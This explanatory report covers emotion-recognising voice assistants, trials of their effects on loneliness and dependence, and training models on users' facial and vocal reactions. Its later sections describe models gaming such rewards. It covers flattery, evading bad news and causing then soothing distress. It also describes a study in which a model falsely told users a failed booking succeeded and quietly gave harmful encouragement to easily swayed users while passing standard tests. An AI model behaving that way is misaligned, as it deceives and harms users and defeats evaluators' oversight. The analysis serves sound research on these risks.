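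A speech-to-speech model might respond best of all, by detecting the flatness in his voice and gently asking whether the knee had kept him awake. But it could also ignore his tone and say, "Great to hear!" The clinic would have to test the model on many recordings to find out, and test it again whenever the supplier updated it.

How much a misreading matters depends on what the clinic does with the result. Suppose 1,000 patients say "I'm fine" and 100 of them are not. Sixty of those 100 sound flat, as do 180 of the 900 who are fine. If a flat voice prompts a ten-second question, the assistant asks 240 patients, which takes 40 minutes in total. If it prompts a ten-minute call from a nurse, the calls take 40 hours, 30 of them with patients who were fine. Both policies miss the 40 patients who are unwell but sound normal. Asking all 1,000 patients the ten-second question would take under three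 hours and give those 40 a chance to speak up, so the best use of the score here may be to decide how gently to ask.

Other businesses may use tone to make more serious decisions. Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* describes how emotional cues could help determine whether a caller must pass another identity check or undergo a fraud review. A nervous customer with a legitimate request might then have trouble reaching her own money. Valence AI, which sells emotion detection for live calls, reports 92% accuracy on its internal benchmarks. If that meant the software flagged 8% of honest callers as suspicious, a bank with 10,000 honest callers a day would wrongly flag 800 of them. A caller could correct a voice interface that wrongly told her she sounded upset, but she might never learn why the bank had blocked her payment.

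### Whether the replies are better

Hume AI tested EVI 3 by having participants talk to it and to OpenAI's GPT-4o for one to three minutes, without knowing which was which, and try to get each to say something interesting. On average, they rated EVI 3 higher on all seven qualities, including empathy and naturalness. TestingCatalog's *Hume AI released EVI 3, a new personalized voice AI model* (2025) gives the number of participants as 1,720.

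In another test, people acted out nine emotions while asking something like "Can you tell what emotion is in my voice?" They rated EVI 3 as better than GPT-4o at recognising eight of the nine. The words were the same for each emotion, so the models couldn't succeed by reading a transcript. But unlike a patient who says "I'm fine", the participants were acting, and they asked about emotion directly, which prompted the models to pay attention to it.

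Cowen also measured the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. It averaged 1.2 seconds for EVI 3, 1.5 for Google's Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-4o. A competitor called Sesame was faster in his data, at about one second, although he wrote that EVI 3 was faster than other voice-to-voice models. All of these comparisons date from 2025, so they don't show how EVI compares with GPT-Live or the current Gemini.

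Hume AI's larger benchmark, Real World VoiceEQ, covers more than 40 voice models. It draws on over a million human ratings, including 785,000 of text-to-speech and 48,000 of speech-to-speech conversation. According to a July 2026 post on Hugging Face, speech-to-speech models varied more than any other category. Some recognised emotion very well but struggled to respond naturally. Others relied mostly on the transcript even though they had the audio.

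In the post's example, a bank's assistant asks whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A confident "Yes" and a hesitant "…yes…" have the same transcript, but the second calls for another question. Hume AI sells custom evaluations and training data for fixing the weaknesses the benchmark finds, so it benefits if customers believe voice models miss such cues. But researchers without that commercial interest have reached similar conclusions.

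*ParaS2S*, a 2025 paper by Shu-wen Yang and colleagues, scored the content and tone of models' spoken replies. Existing speech-to-speech models often failed to respond appropriately to emotion and other cues in the user's voice, and did no better than staged systems. This suggests that access to the audio isn't enough to make a model respond well to tone. The researchers used an automatic judge, which they report agreed well with people. Comparing the judge with people matters because Hume AI found that audio models agreed with trained human raters on pronunciation but less on subjective questions.

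*EchoMind*, also from 2025, tested 12 speech models on scripts whose words gave no clue to the speaker's emotion. Li Zhou and colleagues varied only the delivery, then examined whether each model perceived the vocal cue, reasoned about it and used it in a reply. Even the most advanced models struggled with highly expressive voices, and their replies were less empathetic as a result. Testing these steps separately can show whether a model missed the emotion or detected it and still answered badly.

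These benchmarks evaluate single replies or short exchanges. A sympathetic reply may be best on the first evening, but it could have a different effect on someone who returns for it every night.

### What happens to users over weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial of longer use, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic. This produced nine groups of about 109 people.

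Participants were supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and averaged only slightly more. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

People who used the voices were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but these advantages shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so limiting a chatbot to practical subjects may not prevent attachment to it.

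In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to end the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is hard to interpret because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, although the researchers assigned the voices at random. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by capping some people's time.

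Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The time of year, for example, could have contributed.

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT looked beyond the trial. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or affectionate language, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The effects of voice depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used it.

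OpenAI was studying its own product, but these results are unflattering. They also show a weakness in judging a voice interface by its average user. Suppose 98% of users become slightly happier, by one point on a 100-point scale, and the other 2% become seriously dependent and lose 20 points. The average rises by about 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at the average would release the product and miss the people it had harmed.

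Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in a newer and larger set of trials with about 3,500 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them and more interested in future AI companionship. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

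This matters for expression-based systems because enjoyment faded while attachment grew. A developer who tracked smiles would have recorded the fading enjoyment but might have missed the attachment, and one who tracked return visits could have mistaken the attachment for satisfaction. The study used typed conversations, though, and a voice might strengthen or weaken either effect.

Businesses that use EVI report better results. Contrary Research says that Vonova, which makes customer-support agents, cut operating costs by 40% and raised resolution rates by 20%, and that hpy, which makes software for therapists, increased patients' follow-through on therapeutic tasks by 70%. Neither result comes with a comparison to the same product without emotion scores. Vonova could have saved money simply by automating its calls, and patients might complete more tasks because of reminders that any assistant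 could give.

The randomised trials don't isolate the effect of measuring emotion either. Fang and colleagues changed how expressive ChatGPT sounded, and Kirk and colleagues changed how much it sought a relationship. ChatGPT's voice mode could pick up users' tone, but no group used a version that differed only in whether it responded to that tone. If the engaging voice helped, it might have helped just as much without responding to users' tone.

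A staged system such as EVI would make the missing trial fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group an assistant that receives emotion labels for each user's own voice, and a second group an assistant that receives labels from other people's conversations. Both assistants would have the same voice, language model and instructions, and both would seem to respond to emotion. A third group could use the assistant without labels. If the first group reported less loneliness than the second a month later, the likely reason would be the accuracy of the labels. If the first two groups did equally well and both did better than the third, users would have benefited from an assistant that seemed attentive, whether or not it had read their emotions correctly.

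## How people's reactions become a training signal

Labels in a prompt affect only the current conversation, so even a month of daily conversations wouldn't change the model behind an assistant like EVI. To train on users' emotions, developers have to turn reactions into a number and adjust the model to raise that number. Companies and researchers describe several other practices in similar language, but most don't depend on how anyone reacted to a reply.

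### Four uses of expression data

Developers can put the scores in a prompt, as EVI does. Hume AI gives the example "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated".

They can also use scores to choose training examples, for instance by keeping only recordings in which the speaker sounds warm. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. The researchers generated several spoken replies, measured how closely the emotion in each one matched a human's reference speech, and paired the closest match with the furthest. They kept only pairs with a large enough difference and trained the system to prefer the closer match. These 21,600 pairs made up about 13% of their training data. This method should make the system's voice more like the human's, but the scores don't measure how a listener felt.

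A third option is to use the user's own reaction to a reply as the reward. The last is to play the AI's voice to paid listeners, ask which version they prefer, and reward the model for speech they would choose. Those listeners may be good judges of whether a voice sounds natural, but they didn't need the AI's answer themselves.

| Use of the data | Whose expression or opinion counts | What it changes |
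|---|---|---|
| Scores in a prompt | The user's expression | The current conversation |
| Scores to choose training examples | The expression of whoever speaks in the examples, human or AI | The model, which learns to resemble the chosen examples |
| Users' reactions as reward | The user's expression after a reply | The model, which gives more of the replies that got good reactions |
| Listeners' judgements as reward | Paid listeners' opinion of the AI's voice | The model, which speaks more in the way listeners prefer |

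Only training on users' reactions uses evidence of how users feel about the replies they get.

### From a reaction to a reward

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant for help with a form. The software scores her voice just before and just after the reply. The developer has chosen to measure valence as contentment minus frustration. Before the reply, she scores 0.4 for contentment and 0.2 for frustration, so her valence is 0.2. Afterwards, she scores 0.6 and 0.1, so her valence is 0.5.

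Users may sound happier after almost any reply because the wait is over, so the reward is the rise in valence minus the usual rise, called the baseline. If the baseline is 0.25, a reply that raises valence by 0.3 gets a reward of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. A reply that raises it by 0.1 gets −0.15, even though the user sounds happier.

Over many conversations, the training algorithm makes replies with positive rewards more likely and replies with negative rewards less likely. In full, it looks for the model that maximises

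J(θ) = E[ Σ w_k (s_k,after − s_k,before) − b(x) ] − β D(π_θ ‖ π_0)

Here θ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers, and π_θ is the model with those numbers, which gives each possible reply a probability given the conversation so far, x. E is the average over conversations and the model's replies to them. The sum runs over the emotion labels, where s_k is the score for label k and w_k is the weight the developer gives it. The baseline is b(x).

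The last term is the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, π_0. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π_θ/π_0) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the new model more often gives replies that the old one rarely gave. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

The choice of β matters a great deal when rewards are small. Suppose one reply earns 0.05 on average and another earns 0. In the model that maximises J, the odds of giving the first reply instead of the second are e^(0.05/β) times what they were in the starting model. If β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. If β is 0.01, they rise by a factor of 148, so a slight difference in how people sound can determine which of the two replies the model gives nearly every time. A developer who isn't sure that the scores measure what they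 should has a good reason to keep β high.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which reply is best, because it shifts the score of every reply to the same conversation by the same amount. It mainly reduces noise, so the model can learn from fewer reactions. Developers could use a user's own average as the baseline, or compare several replies at the same moment. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) takes the second approach with a simulated user, whose next emotion counts as +1, 0 or −1. A reply earns credit for scoring higher than the alternatives. Researchers can replay a moment for a simulated user as often as they like, but not for a real user, who has already heard the first reply.

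### Choosing the weights

The formula needs a weight for each emotion, and even perfectly accurate measurements of faces and voices can't supply it. Suppose a tutor can give a student the answer or a hint. The answer raises his contentment by 0.2 and lowers his frustration by 0.1. The hint leaves his contentment unchanged, raises his frustration by 0.1 and raises his interest by 0.3. If one developer counts only contentment and frustration, the answer scores 0.3 and the hint −0.1. Another developer, who thinks a lesson should also interest the student, might add interest at double weight. The hint would then score 0.5 and the answer would still score 0.3.

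Two earlier robots for children were rewarded for different reactions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot chess companion that received a reward when a child's valence rose after the robot tried to be empathic. A different team's robot tutor, tested with 34 preschool children over two months, received a reward based on a weighted sum of valence and engagement. A child who was absorbed in the activity but not smiling could therefore produce a reward for the tutor but not for the chess companion.

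Developers can instead fit the weights to an outcome, as Hume AI suggests for tutors. If interest predicts better exam results, it gets a positive weight. But someone still has to choose the outcome, and training a tutor for exam results doesn't reward it for making students want to keep studying the subject afterwards. Letting students set the weights would at least give the decision to the people it affects, although they might not choose the weights that help them most.

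### Working out what caused a reaction

A reward is useful only if it is assigned to the reply that caused the reaction. People take time to react, so by the time a user smiles, the assistant may have moved on to its next sentence.

TAMER, a method for letting people train software by pressing keys for good and bad behaviour, handles this by spreading credit over recent actions. If an action began at time a and ended at time e, and the person responded at time t, the action's share of the credit is

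c = ∫ f(u) du, from u = t − e to u = t − a

where f(u) describes how likely people are to respond after a delay of u. Suppose delays are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, and a user smiles half a second after an assistant starts its third sentence. A delay of under half a second would mean she was smiling at the third sentence, and a longer one would point to the second. The third sentence therefore gets 30% of the credit and the second gets 70%.

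Conversations are harder than this because the delay may be much longer than a second. A user may laugh at a joke from two minutes ago, or discover the next day that the assistant's directions were wrong. She may also react early, sighing at "unfortunately" before she knows the bad news.

Reactions also have causes outside the conversation, such as a slammed door or a message from a friend. Their effects mostly average out if they are unrelated to the reply. The topic of the conversation matters little when training compares replies to the same question, because a question about a funeral lowers the reward for all of them. But this comparison can't remove the effect of bad news in the reply itself, such as the tenant's missed deadline.

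### Experiments with real reactions

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a model that draws simple pictures. To find out which expressions meant that somebody liked a drawing, they ran a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches. Ratings of quality correlated at 0.58 with contentment, 0.55 with amusement, −0.41 with sadness and −0.58 with concentration, which showed as a frown. The researchers therefore aimed for sketches that evoked more contentment and amusement, and less sadness and concentration. Those choices may suit drawings, but a tutor trained with them would lose reward whenever a student concentrated.

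The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and compared each reaction with that person's average expression. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict reactions from these numbers, and another learned to change them to improve the predicted reaction. This method used the same kind of evidence as reinforcement learning, though it wasn't reinforcement learning itself. The model began to draw cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

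The recordings were noisy. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing, at their own faces on the screen, and in one case at a scribble. They also looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so using one baseline for a whole session would have made later drawings look worse than they were.

The new drawings still did better in two blind tests with other people. In one, 76 people showed more amusement and less sadness at them than at the originals. In the other, 79 people preferred the new drawings in about 62% of choices (2,843 to 1,770). The second test is more convincing because people stated a preference, which the model hadn't trained on. But each person made dozens of choices, so a statistical test that treats every choice as independent would overstate the evidence. Cat drawings are also an unusually easy case because their main purpose is to please the viewer.

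In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 pairs of typed user messages and chatbot replies, then trained new chatbots on this stored data. Their reward combined seven terms. Positive sentiment, improving sentiment and typed laughter (each "ha" counted) made up 44% of the total weight. Another 27% rewarded longer conversations and wordier users. Those terms measure engagement, which advocates of training on emotion hope to replace. The rest rewarded staying on topic and asking questions.

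Ninety online workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, with a maximum total score of 35. Chatbots trained with a KL penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, and those trained without one averaged between 10.6 and 11.9. The chatbots trained with the penalty produced plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, while one trained without it learned to babble a question at every turn.

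The researchers also trained chatbots on one signal at a time. The one trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4, compared with 13.0 for the one trained on upvotes and downvotes. This is the most direct evidence here that reactions can be a better training signal than ratings, but the margins of error overlap, and users had voted so rarely that the second chatbot had little to learn from. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the chatbot did before reinforcement learning, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers attribute this to their rewards not covering everything that makes a good conversation.

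For a much larger study of faces, Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and kept data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of *Super Mario Bros* by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. A camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the character, although it learned only from the keys. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of family or friends in the same room.

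A neural network then used two seconds of video to predict which key each visitor had pressed. Its training data included no video of that visitor. This table shows its accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| What visitors experienced | Accuracy from the face |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor leaderboard | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
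| Both | 78% |

The researchers then trained the character again in simulation, replacing the recorded key presses with the network's guesses. In the first three groups, the character did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with both, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct. So guesses that were 66% accurate, based on people who weren't asked to use their faces, were barely enough to teach the character to run to the right.

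Learning from faces is harder than even this result suggests. The video clips were centred on the key presses, so the network was given the moments when visitors were judging something. A system using a camera in somebody's kitchen would have to find those moments itself. Li and colleagues also had to discard some face recordings because visitors were talking or chewing gum, and people normally talk when they use a voice assistant.

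In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people who weren't trying to teach an AI. The researchers told the 17 participants only that they were recording reactions for research. Participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which outcomes the participants wanted.

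A network learned to estimate the points from movements of the face and head. Its input included video from before and after each event, because people sometimes react in anticipation. The network did not have to label an emotion first, which avoids disputes about whether a frown means anger or concentration. But this method works only if researchers know which events are good for the person, and nobody knows that about most of an assistant's replies.

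The six researchers also tried to rank the three kinds of event themselves by watching the faces with the objects disguised. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than chance. The network did better than chance on recordings it hadn't trained on. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its behaviour to their reactions and earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions.

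Pooling reactions helped in another test, where 14 of the participants watched a robot sort rubbish. The network's ranking of eight robot movements, averaged across viewers, agreed with the correct ranking at 0.70 on the same scale. This is encouraging for developers with many users, but the participants had money at stake and nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks.

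### Simulated users and emotional speech

Collecting real reactions takes time and money, so some researchers have replaced the user with software. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent had a language model play people who needed emotional support. For each conversation, it received a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model being trained, it reasoned about how such a person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100. Rewarding the whole conversation avoided the problem of delayed reactions, but a clumsy reply halfway through could also be rewarded if the final score was high.

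They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. Wang and colleagues report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy. They call the rewards "verifiable" because each score follows from reasoning that anyone can inspect, but a real person in the same situation might still feel differently.

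Training also shifted the model from offering solutions toward showing empathy, raising its score from strongly negative to about +4 on a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy). It praised users more, while advice remained rare. This behavior matches the researchers' prompt, which told the model to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them. A model helping a tenant with a legal deadline would need a different prompt and reward.

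Wang and colleagues also tried a simulated user who accepted fewer suggestions and was slower to reveal feelings. Models trained with this user did worse, even when the test used the same reserved user. The best score on the ordinary test fell from 79.2 to 66.4, and a version of the model that didn't write out its reasoning reached only 19.8. The researchers suggest that the reserved user gave too little feedback to learn from. Real users who hide their feelings might cause the same problem.

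Work on speech has mostly rewarded how the AI sounds. The reward model in *EchoChat* (2026) receives the user's audio, an estimate of the user's emotion and the spoken reply. It rates the words from 0 to 5 for empathy, and gives the voice 1 if its tone suits the user's emotion and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers synthesised replies in the wrong tone to teach it the difference. *SDiaReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 11,000 pairs of spoken dialogues to judge content, coherence, naturalness and how closely speech resembles casual conversation.

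Neither reward depends on how the user sounds after hearing the reply. If a user finds a sympathetic voice patronising, *EchoChat*'s reward model could still give it the highest score. There seem to be no public experiments that train a current speech model on real users' voices or faces. The best evidence on real reactions still comes from work with drawings, simple chatbots and games between 2018 and 2020.

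### What Hume AI has disclosed

Hume AI has advertised training on users' reactions more openly than most companies, but its public statements don't show that it does this. Its strongest statement is a claim on its website that EVI improves itself by learning from users' reactions, but the claim included no method or data.

Contrary Research describes a technique that sounds similar, "reinforcement learning from human expression" (RLHE), as improving a model's outputs "based on the preferred qualities of any human voice". That is closer to rewarding speech that listeners like than to rewarding replies that leave users happier. A reply could easily do the first without the second, since a caller might love a warm voice but be worse off because it gave her the wrong deadline. The description is a single sentence in an outside profile, so it is weak evidence about how RLHE works.

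In January 2026, Hume AI announced a "voice gym" that uses reinforcement learning to make models "more realistic and emphatic" ("emphatic" may be a misprint for "empathic"). A gym in reinforcement learning is usually a set of practice tasks that return rewards automatically, so Hume AI's could use simulated callers, predictions of listeners' ratings or something else. The announcement doesn't specify the reward, but paid listeners can judge how realistic the AI's voice sounds without knowing how the user reacted.

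No public controlled study appears to show that RLHE or the voice gym has improved users' well-being. A fair test would randomly assign people to a model with or without this training.

### Reactions, ratings and later reports

Developers who don't want to rely on reactions can ask users to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or ask them later whether the assistant helped, but each method misses different people.

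| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice or face after a reply | No effort for users, but developers must record and score them | Many replies, if users allow recording and stay to react | Favours pleasant news and expressive users |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Very little for developers, a click for users | Few replies | Favours the opinions of people who bother to click |
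| Self-report weeks later | A message and several minutes of each user's time | Very few users, and no single reply | Depends on memory and on who answers |

The experiments support the main complaint about ratings, that people stop giving them. In the 2019 chatbot study, Jaques and colleagues told users to vote on replies, but votes were even rarer than typed laughter. The museum visitors in the study by Li and colleagues pressed keys often at first and much less later. Users keep reacting without extra effort as long as they stay. But a user who gets what she needs and hangs up leaves no reaction, while a confused user stays and gives several.

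Coverage is less of an advantage when each reaction carries little information. For comparing two versions of an assistant, the value of n measurements that correlate at r with the outcome is roughly proportional to n × r². If expression scores correlate with well-being at 0.1, as in the earlier illustrative chain, 10,000 of them are worth 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. If later self-reports correlate at 0.7, 200 of them are worth almost as much, 200 × 0.7² = 98. This assumes the assistant affects the scores only through well-being and not, for example, by avoiding bad news.

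Scoring people's expressions may also cost about as much as surveying them. Contrary Research lists prices of up to $0.08 a minute for Hume AI's first Expression Measurement API. At that price, scoring 10,000 five-minute calls would cost $4,000, though a developer with an open model could pay less. Paying 200 users $10 each to answer a few questions would cost $2,000.

A developer could also combine the methods by asking a random sample of users for a later report and choosing the weights that best predict their answers. The reward would then be based on what users said about their lives instead of the developer's guess about which emotions matter. With 200 answers, the developer could estimate weights for a few broad measures, such as valence and arousal, but not reliably for 48 separate emotions. The developer would have to repeat the survey after training, because training a model to produce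 pleasant reactions in users may change what those reactions predict.

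## What happens when a model is optimised for good reactions

If students tend to smile when they have just understood something, counting their smiles before an AI tutor is trained on them is a fair way to find out which lessons work. Once smiles are used for training, a tutor that sometimes tells jokes or gives away answers will do so more often if students smile at that too. The link between smiling and understanding can then disappear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

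In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as their basic reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

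Hibbard was right about the classifier, but accurate recognition solves only part of the problem. If an assistant praises someone's hopeless business plan and she smiles, a classifier would be correct to detect a human face and a genuine smile, even though the praise was undeserved.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a model too much against an imperfect reward. Having people judge replies at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold reward to check whether the replies were improving.

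Both scores rose at first, but then the gold reward levelled off and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. A developer who could see only the smaller model's score would have thought training was still going well.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward followed the curve

R = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best point loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward also rose and fell, but along a different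 curve.

They also worked out what random errors alone would do. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward rises whenever the measured reward does, but only by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between them. If expression scores correlated with well-being at 0.1, as in the earlier illustrative chain, a gain of 100 points in the score would bring one point of well-being. Most of the effort would be wasted, but it would do no harm. The gold reward fell in the experiments, so this simple kind of noise can't have been the only error. For expression-based training, the most likely causes of such a fall are systematic errors, such as the penalty for bad news.

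Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model from reaching the point where the gold reward declines, but it didn't raise the peak in these experiments. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 generation, and their gold reward was itself a model's output. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)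 points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of more preference data. So developers who hope to collect millions of smiles can't use that work to predict how much further the extra data would let them train.

### A flattering reply and an honest one

A small example shows how fast this can happen. A user asks an assistant about her business plan. An honest reply earns an expression score of 0.3 and a flattering one earns 0.7. The starting model flatters 10% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best model for the developer's objective gives each reply with a probability proportional to

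starting probability × exp(reward/β)

At β = 0.2, the flattering reply has a weight of 0.1 × e^3.5, or 3.3, and the honest one has a weight of 0.9 × e^1.5, or 4.0. The flattering reply's share is 3.3/7.3, or about 45%. The last column of the table assumes that an honest reply is worth +1 to the user and a flattering one −1.

| Model | Flattering replies | Average expression score | Average benefit to the user |
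|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 14% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.2 | 45% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 0.64 | −0.72 |

In this example users are worse off from the start, whereas the gold reward in the experiments rose at first. Adding a third reply to the example reproduces that rise. Suppose the starting model gives a confusing answer 50% of the time, an honest one 40% and a flattering one 10%, and that confusing answers score −0.3 because they frustrate people. The share of honest answers rises to 52% at β = 0.5, because training has removed most of the confusing ones, then falls to 34% at β = 0.2 and 7% at β = 0.1. Early training can therefore help users and give a developer good reason to continue.

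In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if replies that agree earn a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extreme rewards can matter more than the average. For example, suppose 10% of replies are flattering before training. Honest replies score 0.3 and most flattering ones score 0.2, but one flattering reply in 20 is exactly what the user wants to hear and scores 1.0. With weak optimisation (β = 1), flattery falls slightly, to 9.6%. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.1), it rises to 86%, and nearly all of it comes from replies that score 1.0. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised model would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

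The starting model matters too. If it flatters in only one of every 1,000 replies, optimising for the original scores raises flattery to just 5% of replies at β = 0.1, but to 75% at β = 0.05. Good initial training gives some protection, but stronger optimisation can overcome it.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models and found that many favoured agreement on some prompts, and that this bias predicted whether training would make a model more sycophantic. They studied written replies and preferences, but the formula would apply equally to a reward from a voice or a face.

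### How a model could earn better expressions

A model could raise expression scores without helping anyone. Researchers have already observed some of the ways this could happen, mostly with typed or simulated feedback, and the others are predictions.

| Behaviour | Why the score would rise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praise and agreement please people | Observed with typed conversations and ratings |
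| Cheerful evasion of bad news | Users can't react to news they haven't heard | Observed with simulated users who gave ratings |
| Going for laughs or relief | These reactions are easy to detect | Observed harmlessly in drawings; predicted for assistants |
| Causing distress, then soothing it | The user's mood improves sharply at the end | Predicted |
| Favouring expressive users | Their reactions move the total more | Predicted from measured differences between people |
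| Users performing for the system | A louder sigh gets a better answer | People's faces became easier to read when researchers told them their faces counted; performing to get better answers is predicted |

The smiling cats in the sketch experiment did no harm. A medical assistant that makes a patient laugh whenever he mentions chest pain might.

Whether an assistant gains by causing distress depends on how the developer calculates its reward. Suppose a user's valence is 0.2 and a plain answer would raise it to 0.4. The assistant could instead hint that she has a serious problem, which lowers her valence to −0.3, then reassure her, which raises it to 0.4. If the developer adds up every change, the fall of 0.5 and the rise of 0.7 give a total of 0.2, the same as for the plain answer. If the developer counts only improvements, the assistant scores 0.7. The software could also leave out the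 fall by accident, because a frightened user may go quiet and give it no speech to score.

The signal would also weaken if users performed their emotions for the system. Museum visitors who knew that their faces would count made clearer expressions, and expressions like these would help a developer at first. But a user who exaggerates her frustration to get a shorter answer is giving an instruction, and the developer would be wrong to record it as misery.

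### Models trained on users' approval

The most direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit users comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy-like talks, booking a trip, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

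Rewarding the model only for user approval produced harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if told, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

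Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and earlier messages and gave them harmful encouragement. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so the average user would have no reason to complain. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

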